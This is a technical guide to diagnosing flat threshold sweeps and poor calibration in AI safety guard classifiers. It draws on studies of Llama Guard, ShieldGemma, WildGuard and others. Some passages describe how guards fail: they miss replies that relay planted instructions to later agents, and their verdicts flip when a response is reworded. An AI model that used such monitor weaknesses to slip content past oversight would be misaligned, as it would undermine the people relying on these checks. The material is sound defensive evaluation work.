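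Lowering the threshold to where the scores were did not fix that classifier. Ghosal and colleagues chose thresholds that caught at least 90% of damaged slices on validation scans. On the test scans, those thresholds caught all the damaged slices but correctly cleared only 0.5% to 1.1% of the undamaged ones. So a plot can show where to look for a better threshold even when no threshold meets the requirement.

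### Step 5: a sweep at the observed scores

The evaluator should try every distinct score as a cutoff, just as when choosing a threshold. For the ten prompts with sharpened scores, this gives eleven operating points, while the grid of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave one.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents that use tools, had 192 distinct scores for each scoring method. It tested 386 thresholds, made up of every score, a value between each neighbouring pair, both extremes and zero. These can produce at most 193 different sets of decisions, but the in-between values are still useful because they show whether the program flags an item that scores exactly at the threshold.

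Some thresholds removed every false alarm on the benign cases, but at those thresholds the guardrail caught only a limited share of the unauthorised actions. No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. A complete sweep can support that claim for the test cases, whereas a grid of five thresholds could miss a good one between them.

With a million items, a sweep at every score is unwieldy, but quantiles of the safe items' scores work well instead. The evaluator picks thresholds that flag 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5% of safe items and measures recall at each. Tied scores may push some of these rates above or below their targets, so the evaluator should report the actual rates.

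Thresholds near 1 need to be reported with all their digits. In an earlier experiment, Xiao's rule for limiting false alarms gave a threshold of 0.999981053592889, which a table with four decimal places would show as 1.0000. At this threshold, DonkeyRail raised no false alarms on 192 new legitimate replies, but it missed all 13 replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents.

The classifier ranked the replies wrongly, so scores with more digits would not have helped. The area under the ROC curve for those harmful replies against the legitimate ones was 0.41, which means the legitimate replies tended to score higher. If a complete sweep finds many operating points and all of them are bad, the evaluator can stop looking for a better threshold.

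### Step 6: unrounded logits

If step 2 showed a large tie at 1, the evaluator should use the gap between the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" as the score, without converting it to a probability. If a service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, subtracting one label's log-probability from the other's gives the same gap. However, some services return only the few most likely tokens, which may not include the less likely label.

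If the tied scores separate, rounding caused the tie. If the gaps are all multiples of 1/8 or a similar fraction, the rounding happened in the logits. Converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards adds no information, so the guard has to run again with at least its final layer in float32.

Low precision is common in published work. Pinneri and Louizos ran ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian in bfloat16 and Llama Guard in float16. They moved Granite Guardian's final layer to float32 because its training was unstable, not to get finer scores.

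If the distinct gaps are still in a poor order, the guard has a ranking problem that the rounding was hiding.

### Step 7: borderline items

An empty range may just mean that the test set is easy. To check, the evaluator can add items close to the line between allowed and forbidden. Good sources include real requests that annotators disagreed on and pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact. If the new items score inside the range, the old test set was too easy. If they also cluster at the ends, the guard is confident even about hard cases.

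Easy safe items can be as misleading as easy unsafe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgments written by Xiao's agent, but it flagged 37 of the same agent's 48 replies to legitimate requests to quote a record. A test set of only acknowledgments would have given a false-positive rate of zero.

An evaluator needs labels that don't come from the guard or anything too similar to it. DonkeyRail's classifier measures overlap in wording, and its original test labels depended on whether a reply contained a fixed role-play phrase. The area under its ROC curve was 0.998 on those labels. Xiao instead passed each reply to two more agents and counted it as harmful only if both carried out the planted instruction. Across two experiments, the area under the curve for distinguishing these harmful replies from legitimate ones was 0.53, barely better than chance.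 Xiao cautions that the two figures come from different texts, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Hand-picked borderline items don't show how often such cases occur in real traffic, so an evaluator should keep results on them separate from results on the representative sample.

### Step 8: the calibration limits

Calibration is worth checking only after the earlier steps, because they show whether the scores are probabilities at all. The evaluator can then apply the two limits on a calibrated guard's errors from the section on bad calibration.

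The edges of the flat stretch from step 3 give a stricter test than the ends of the grid. For the sharpened ten prompts, the grid ends at 0.7, so up to 30% of flagged items can be safe. The flat stretch ends at 0.88, which lowers that limit to 12%. One of the five flagged prompts (20%) is safe, which is within the first limit and over the second, but five prompts are too few to prove anything.

### What an empty range says about traffic

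An evaluator who finds no scores in the range among n items still has to allow for items that the sample missed. The limit of about 3/n on their share of traffic, q, comes from setting the chance of an empty sample to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it when they report no complications from an operation in a sample of more than 30 patients.

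| Items, none in the range | Upper limit on the true share | Requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A threshold change that alters no decisions in a 300-item test could still alter 10,000 decisions in a million requests. That is about as many false alarms as a filter with a 1% limit is allowed in total.

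The limit on how much recall can change is usually looser, because recall depends only on the unsafe items. If 50 of the 300 items are unsafe, up to about 6% of them could score in the range, so recall could change by up to about 6 percentage points.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests that find no harmful outputs. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a test would find no harmful outputs 59% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%. The same calculation applies to scores in a range.

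The rule assumes independent items, but benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 variations each. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the sample is equivalent to about 88 independent prompts, which raises the limit from 1% to 3.4%. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate and recommends modeling the clustering itself for a formal result.

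Even a huge test set can't limit how often an event might occur in traffic of a different kind. Kaur argues that the event could be confined to inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up most of the real traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers ordinary use. Real attacks might look more like the benchmarks, but no large public collection of them exists to test this.

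### Interpolated rates

Some programs store only the points of the ROC curve and draw a straight line between them to estimate the rates at thresholds in between, instead of simply counting the errors at each threshold. This affected all 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail. For one of them, the repository reported a false-positive rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5, while Xiao's direct count found 23 false alarms on 1,500 harmless texts, or 1.5%.

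That configuration was a decision tree with a single split on BLEU, a measure of the word sequences that two texts share. Such a tree can give only two scores. If each score equals the share of positives among the test texts on its side of the split, the scores are about 0.985 and 0.003. The actual false-positive rate is 1.5% with the threshold at the higher score and 100% with it at the lower one, where the tree flags everything. A straight line between those two points gives a false-positive rate of 50.1% at a threshold of 0.5, almost exactly the published figure.

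The same line also turns a flat sweep into one with a steep slope.

| Threshold | False-positive rate from the line | False-positive rate by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.5% |

No decision changes between these thresholds, but an evaluator who saw only the middle column would conclude that the threshold mattered a lot. The error was much smaller for a DonkeyRail classifier that combined three measures of overlap, presumably because it had many more distinct scores. Its reported rate was 2.2% and its counted rate was 1.9%.

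The area under the curve has a related problem. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, points out that a yes-or-no test has only one real operating point, so the area depends on how a program draws the rest of the curve. The area equals the average of recall and specificity (the share of safe items that the guard allows) if the program draws straight lines, and their product if it draws steps.

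In Muschelli's example of 169 cases, recall is 58.8% and specificity is 61.9%, and the area under the ROC curve is either 0.604 or 0.364, depending on which of two Stata commands computes it. Each number is correct under its own definition, but the choice of definition can change the result when an evaluator compares a hard-label guard with one that has graded scores. It's simpler to compare the two guards at the hard-label guard's only operating point.

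### Stable thresholds, unstable wording

A sweep changes the threshold but not the text, so it can't show how the guard would score the same message if it were worded differently.

Pinneri and Louizos report a guard's safety scores for two versions of a chatbot's refusal. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Converted so that higher means more likely unsafe, the scores are 0.02 and 0.59. The guard therefore allows the first and flags the second at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The sweep is flat over that range, even though the decision depends on how the chatbot phrased its refusal.

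The rewording moved the score by 4.3 in log-odds, more than twice the width of the window from 0.3 to 0.7. A change that large can move an item from one side of the window to the other.

To see how common this is, Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model rephrase responses based on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. They recorded how often at least one rephrasing changed the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The table groups the original responses by score, where a higher score again means more likely unsafe.

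| Guard | Verdict changed, original 0.75 or above | Original between 0.25 and 0.75 | Original 0.25 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

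Sweeping the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 could not change any decision on the originals in the outer two groups, but rewording reversed between 36% and 75% of the confident "unsafe" verdicts.

Those percentages are probably too high, because one successful rephrasing out of several was enough to count and some rephrasings changed the meaning. The group was also probably small, given values like 50%, 60% and 75%. The same small model decided which rephrasings to keep, and on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the study's standard for equivalence. The paper's main text reports over 90% precision on very similar pairs, but at that standard the model reached 90% only with a confidence filter so strict that it found just 6.5% of the true matches.

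The evidence from hand-written refusals, which Pinneri and Louizos checked themselves, is cleaner. They gave these refusals to Llama Guard 3 8B as answers to many prompts. The scores hardly differed on average, but for 12 of the 19 alternative wordings, the score moved by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. Such large shifts seem to be rare for plain refusals.

Rates within score groups can also change when no verdict does. Temperature scaling changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but ShieldGemma's rate in the middle group fell from 50% to 3% after scaling. The rate was diluted because scaling moved responses that the classifier had scored confidently into the middle group. An evaluator who tests wording before and after a change to the scores should keep the items in their original groups.

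### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of −1 and 2 give the same decisions | The threshold isn't connected | Fix the decision code and rerun the sweep |
| Some items stay unflagged at −1 | Missing scores, or a second condition | List those items and check their scores |
| Some items stay flagged at 2 | Another rule blocks them | Measure the guard's decision on its own |
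| Only two distinct scores | Hard labels | Look for label probabilities |
| About ten distinct scores | Ratings or votes | Sweep at those values |
| A large tie at exactly 1 or 0 | Rounding | Recompute from the logits |
| Many distinct scores, all far from the range | Saturation or an easy test set | Sweep at the observed scores, then add borderline items |
| All scores on one side of the range | Scores too low or too high overall | Plot log-odds and move the range |
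| No saved scores below an old cut-off | Incomplete data | Score and label the discarded items |
| Error rates change but the flagged items don't | Interpolation | Count at each threshold |
| Accuracy stays the same but the flagged items change | Errors that cancel out | Report recall and the false-positive rate |
| Too many errors for the calibration limits | Bad calibration, or labels that follow another policy | Check the labels, then recalibrate on separate data |

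More than one row can apply. If a guard has both rounded scores and an easy test set, fixing the rounding alone may leave the range empty.

### What to report

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't show that the count was zero unless the reader knows the denominator and the rounding. For example, if four of 1,000 decisions change, the result still rounds to "0% of decisions changed."

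An evaluator who runs a reasoning guard five times on each prompt should also say whether the counts refer to prompts or runs. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't tell from that figure what share of responses were harmful.

Readers also need to know which choices were made before the results. For its toxicity classifier, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* fixed the model version, thresholds and analysis, and had an outside service timestamp them before any scoring. The analysis program then crashed on an unusual line-break character, so the paper labels the final table as corrected after the outputs existed. This lets readers judge the change.

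A published sweep should include:

- the guard's version, its instructions, the number format and the formula that produced the scores
- whether the program flags items that score exactly at the threshold
- the source of the test items, the number of safe and unsafe ones, and the number with missing scores
- the number of distinct scores, and the size and make-up of the largest tie
- the thresholds at full precision, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results
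- whole-number counts of safe and unsafe items flagged at each threshold, without interpolation
- the number of decisions that changed, and the nearest scores on either side of any flat stretch
- if no item scored in the range, the upper limit on the true share, with an allowance for related prompts
- the treatment of ties in any area under the curve
- separate results for borderline items and for reworded ones

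## What can make the threshold adjustable again?

How to fix a flat sweep depends on what information about each item is still available. With the guard's logits, an evaluator can compute a working threshold in a few lines of arithmetic. If the logits are gone and many items share the same stored score, separating them requires rerunning the guard or running a different model. If a service returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the evaluator has to get the missing information from outside the guard.

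### Stretching the crowded ends

The simplest repair is to sweep the logit gap instead of the score, as in step 6 of the diagnosis. Gaps from −15 to 15 correspond to scores from 0.0000003 to 0.9999997, so evenly spaced steps in the gap cover the crowded ranges near 0 and 1 that an ordinary grid of scores skips.

Temperature scaling achieves the same thing but keeps the familiar scale from 0 to 1. The developer fits the temperature T on labelled items by choosing the value with the lowest average negative log-likelihood. An item with gap g then scores 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), so it reaches a threshold t when:

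g ≥ T × ln(t / (1 − t))

Converting that gap back into a probability gives the threshold on the raw scores that flags the same items:

raw threshold = tᵀ / (tᵀ + (1 − t)ᵀ)

The table shows this conversion for three of the temperatures that Hu fitted.

| Temperature | 0.3 after scaling | 0.5 after scaling | 0.7 after scaling | 0.9 after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.092 | 0.5 | 0.908 | 0.9974 |
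| 6.2 | 0.0052 | 0.5 | 0.9948 | 0.9999988 |
| 9.0 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.999999997 |

With a temperature of 9, sweeping the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 covers raw scores from about 0.0005 to 0.9995. In log-odds, the window widens from 1.7 to 15.3. The wider window contains many more items, but scaling keeps the items in the same order, so a sweep over the raw log-odds could already reach all of those operating points.

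If an application uses a fixed threshold other than 0.5, the developer has to adjust it after scaling. An application that blocks at 0.9 needs a gap of 2.2 before scaling and 19.8 afterwards, so the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.56 to keep blocking the same messages.

Scaling can't separate tied scores. Multiplying the log-odds of the ten prompts from the first section by 10 made their sweep flat, and a temperature of 10 reverses that exactly. But if the sharpened scores were rounded to two decimals first, three prompts stay at 1 and four at 0 because their log-odds are infinite. After the same temperature is applied to the rounded scores, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 flag six, five and three prompts, compared with seven, five and two originally. The sweep is no longer flat, but one unsafe prompt still scores 0.

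The same problem arises with probabilities stored in bfloat16. A temperature of 9 lowers 0.996, the largest bfloat16 value below 1, to 0.65, but scores already rounded to 1 stay at 1. No scores fall between 0.65 and 1, so a sweep from 0.7 to 0.99 is still flat. The evaluator has to scale the logit gaps instead of the saved probabilities.

### What one temperature fixed

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, provides the clearest evidence that temperature scaling can work. It takes about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, and roughly half of the items are harmful. They range from jailbreak prompts to moral judgments and statements about minority groups. Six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards classified the items.

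For each general-purpose model, Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, fitted a temperature on a random half and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits. The last column gives the model's error rate on the half of the items where it was most confident.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Errors in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
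| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 33.2% |

Scaling sharply reduced ECE for every model but did not change the last column. After scaling, OLMo is about as well calibrated as Qwen2.5-7B, but it makes nearly three times as many errors on the items it is most confident about.

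Llama-3.1-8B had the highest temperature and still had an ECE above 10% after scaling. Its errors are mostly false positives, since it flags 85% of benign items. Temperature scaling can't correct this bias because it shrinks the log-odds of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts by the same factor. Platt scaling, which Hu didn't test, also adds a constant to the log-odds. This can correct the bias, but it can also change the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

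Hu reports no temperatures for the four guards. They had less calibration error to correct, with average ECEs from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models on the same items.

A fitted temperature also applies to only one version of the instructions. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false-positive rate on the moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Temperature scaling can't undo this change because it doesn't alter any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

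### A temperature from other data

Liu and colleagues saw much smaller gains when they tried to repair the guards in their audit. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used it unchanged on all the other test sets.

They also tested two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input, here a single space, and treats the guard's answer as its built-in bias. It divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, which amounts to subtracting the blank input's log-odds from every item's. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the guard's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled items.

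The table gives each guard's average ECE over the seven sets of prompts.

| Guard | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
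| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Contextual calibration helped five guards slightly and made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of being safe to a prompt that is just a single space, so the method adds 5.3 to every prompt's log-odds of being unsafe. A threshold of 0.5 after this correction is equivalent to a raw threshold of 0.005. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is unsafe, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe.

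Contextual calibration also does little to fix a flat sweep. It shifts the 0.3–0.7 threshold window along the log-odds scale without widening it. For WildGuard, the shifted window covers raw scores from 0.002 to 0.012, which is still only 1.7 wide in log-odds.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE of all six guards. It pushes the average prediction towards an even split between safe and unsafe, which is wrong for a test set that is mostly one or the other. On HarmBench it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%.

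On chatbot responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for eight of nine guards, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. The ninth, MD-Judge, wasn't overconfident before scaling, and its average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

The results probably differ from Hu's mainly because of the fitting data. Hu's two halves came from the same seven benchmarks, while XSTest is a small collection of 450 prompts with an unusual purpose. Liu and colleagues checked this by fitting temperatures on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix's own training data. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE was 28.6% without scaling, 26.0% with the temperature fitted on XSTest and 19.9% with the one fitted on the 100 examples.

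Even 19.9% is poor. Llama-Guard missed 61% of the unsafe prompts in that set and flagged only 2% of the safe ones, so it leans towards "safe", which changing the temperature can't correct. The search also stopped at a temperature of 5, while five of Hu's six models needed a higher one.

Pooling may make Hu's results look somewhat better than Liu and colleagues' averages. If a model is overconfident on one benchmark and underconfident on another, the two errors can partly cancel in a pooled ECE. OLMo's ECE before scaling was 12.7% on the pooled items, but its average over the seven benchmarks was 17.2%. The two figures were nearly equal for the other models. Hu doesn't report results for the separate benchmarks after scaling.

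### Ties from isotonic regression

Some calibration methods make the threshold less adjustable. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Wherever a safe item scores above an unsafe one, it gives neighbouring items the same score.

On the ten prompts, isotonic regression gives 0 to the three lowest-scoring prompts, 0.5 to the middle four and 1 to the top three, which reduces the number of operating points from eleven to four. Before the regression, the guard caught four of the five unsafe prompts with one false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Afterwards, its closest options are to catch three with no false alarms or all five with two.

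The area under the ROC curve doesn't show the loss. On these prompts the area rises from 0.88 to 0.92, because each pair tied at 0.5 counts as half right and some of those pairs used to be in the wrong order. More data usually produces more steps, but ties remain. A developer who wants isotonic probabilities can also keep the raw score and use it to order the items within each step.

### Averaging over wordings

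When items have tied scores and nobody saved the logits, the evaluator needs a new measurement of each item. Running the guard again with the same instructions usually gives the same answer, but rewording the instructions can change the score substantially. In the vision-language models that Weng and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of an input's score across 15 wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30.

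Averaging the scores across wordings turns that instability into a graded score. Suppose two images both score 1.00 with the original instructions, but one scores near 1 with all 15 wordings, while the other scores near 1 with nine and near 0 with six. Their averages are about 1.0 and 0.6, so a threshold can separate them. If every score is close to 0 or 1, the average is roughly the fraction of wordings that score near 1, which has 16 possible values.

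The averaged scores were better probabilities than those from single wordings. They had a lower negative log-likelihood than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to pick that wording. But single wordings were a weak baseline, because the typical one did worse than giving every image a score of 0.5.

Fifteen wordings take fifteen runs per item. Three recovered 60% of the improvement over a typical single wording, and seven recovered 83%.

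Labelled data can make most of those runs unnecessary. The researchers used training labels from one benchmark to choose a single wording and a calibration curve. On that benchmark, this gave an ECE of 4.2%, compared with 4.9% for a calibrated average of all 15 wordings, though the average held up better on the other benchmark. With a 5% false-positive budget, one wording chosen for that budget caught 30.7% of unsafe images on the first benchmark, compared with 29.7% for the uncalibrated average. So a developer who has labels from the right source probably doesn't need to average across wordings.

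### Combining reasoning with a direct answer

Getting a second score from a reasoning guard takes less compute, because the same model can also answer without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues took the unweighted average of the two scores.

If the reasoned scores are all exactly 0 or 1, the average of the direct and reasoned scores is (1 + d)/2 for an item that the guard flags after reasoning and d/2 for any other item, where d is the item's direct score. Items flagged after reasoning therefore score at least 0.5, all others score at most 0.5, and the direct score orders the items within each group.

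Averaging the two scores can help the guard from the earlier example, which had zero recall at a 1% false-positive rate because 12 of 500 safe prompts and 400 of 500 unsafe ones tied at exactly 1. Suppose five of those 12 safe prompts and 320 of those 400 unsafe ones have direct scores of at least 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 on the average then flags only those 325 prompts, which gives 64% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

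With QwQ-32B on CovidQA, the average caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 70.6% for reasoning alone. Chegini and colleagues report that the average consistently matched or beat the better of the two modes across the hallucination test sets, in both accuracy and recall at the false-positive limit. They show this only for hallucination detection, where reasoning sometimes helped. It's less clear that the average would beat the direct score on safety data, where reasoning lowered recall at the strict limit for every model. Averaging also requires a short extra run on top of the full reasoning run.

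A simpler fix is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on ToxicChat, asking for 90% certainty raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Answering without reasoning still gave better recall overall.

Changing the percentage in an instruction such as "flag this only if you are 90% certain" differs from moving a threshold across fixed scores, because the model runs again each time. It may flag something at 95% that it allowed at 90%. An evaluator who varies the percentage should therefore measure both the false positive and false negative rates at every setting.

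### Using the whole rating

A model that rates content on a scale assigns a probability to every rating but writes only one. Suppose a judge model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7, 30% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7, 30% of a 6 and 10% of a 5. It writes 7 both times, but the probability-weighted average ratings are 7.5 and 6.5.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether this extra detail is useful. Four judge models compared pairs of chatbot answers and were scored on whether they favoured the answer that people preferred. Using the average judgment instead of the most likely one gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons of the two methods.

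Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B rated answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning, its most likely rating was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, comparing the averages was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A finer scale was a poor substitute. With ratings from 1 to 99, Llama still tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%. The judges apparently used mostly the same few numbers.

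Llama's ratings lost some useful detail when it reasoned first. Their average spread fell from 0.101 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of the averages fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which a reasoning guard also does.

These figures measure how well a model picks the better of two answers, which is a different task from blocking unsafe ones, so they don't show how much a guard's recall would improve. But the method takes almost no extra work if the service returns token probabilities. An evaluator should check that the service returns a probability for every rating, because leaving out the unlikely ratings shifts the average.

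### Predicting whether a verdict is right

If only hard labels are available, the score has to come from other information. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict on a given text is correct. They wanted to monitor guards at companies whose privacy rules forbid staff to read customers' messages.

A predicted probability c that the verdict is correct converts directly into a score for "unsafe":

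- If the guard said "unsafe", the score is c.
- If the guard said "safe", the score is 1 − c.

If a "safe" verdict has a 35% chance of being correct, the content gets an unsafe score of 0.65, and a threshold of 0.5 changes the verdict to "unsafe". A developer can sweep the threshold over this score as with any other.

Faulkner and colleagues used three guards, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and chose to ignore their internals even though they could have read them. They collected the guards' verdicts on 13 labelled datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. For each test, they trained the predictor on 12 datasets and tested it on the other, so it was always tested on an unfamiliar kind of traffic.

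The most accurate predictor was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions. Granite Guardian's verdicts were right 58% of the time on average, and reversing the ones that GPT-5.4 judged wrong would have raised that to 84%. But with only two labels, judging a verdict wrong is the same as choosing the other label, so GPT-5.4 was in effect a second guard. The main comparison is with accepting every verdict, which doesn't show whether asking GPT-5.4 to classify the text directly would have worked as well. GPT-5.4's interface also gave no probabilities, so using it added another hard label instead of a score.

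Smaller models that Faulkner and colleagues trained did produce probabilities. The best, based on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, gave a correct verdict a higher probability than an incorrect one in 73% to 78% of pairs, depending on the guard. Its scores could therefore help rank the guard's decisions, but they were poor probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6% to 23.0%. The cost formula for choosing a threshold would give bad results with them.

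The ordering was good enough to settle some decisions automatically. If the most trusted verdicts were accepted and the rest went to another check, 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the guard, could be accepted with no more than 10% of those wrong. With a 15% error limit, the range was 38% to 52%. These are the best results for each guard, and finding the cut-offs required the test labels, which a company that can't read its traffic wouldn't have.

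A predictor based on Llama-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy for both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. A small network that read only a numerical summary of each text needed much less compute and ranked verdicts almost as well as Phi-4. A more private version reduced that summary to noisy ones and zeros. For two of the three guards, it could accept fewer than 2% of verdicts at a 10% error rate.

All of this requires thousands of labelled examples, a separate predictor for each guard and an extra model run for every message. If the hard labels come from a general-purpose model that accepts instructions, asking it for a confidence rating is much easier. In Hu's tests, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the label probability for all six models, though it was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

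### When a fixed verdict is enough

A developer doesn't need an adjustable threshold if the guard's only operating point meets the requirements on representative traffic. Having several fixed guards to choose from can also give a rough range of operating points. The table shows average results over six benchmarks for the four guards Hu tested.

| Guard | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
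| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 65.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 89.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 83.3% |

On these items, WildGuard is a better choice than Aegis because it catches more and raises fewer false alarms. All four classifiers would need a higher threshold to meet a 1% limit on false alarms. ShieldGemma's recall is low partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

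Whether a fixed verdict is acceptable also depends on what happens to flagged messages. Suppose WildGuard has these error rates on 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe. It flags 89 of the unsafe messages and 1,297 safe ones. Blocking every flagged message would be a bad product decision, because 94% of the flags are wrong. If the flagged messages go to a slower, more accurate check instead, that check has to run on only 14% of the traffic, but the 11 unsafe messages that WildGuard didn't flag never reach it.

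A fixed verdict is harder to maintain, however. Developers can still use stored safe prompts to check whether an update has made the guard too strict, but without scores they can't set a new threshold. They can only go back to the old version, switch guards or add one of the other scores described above.
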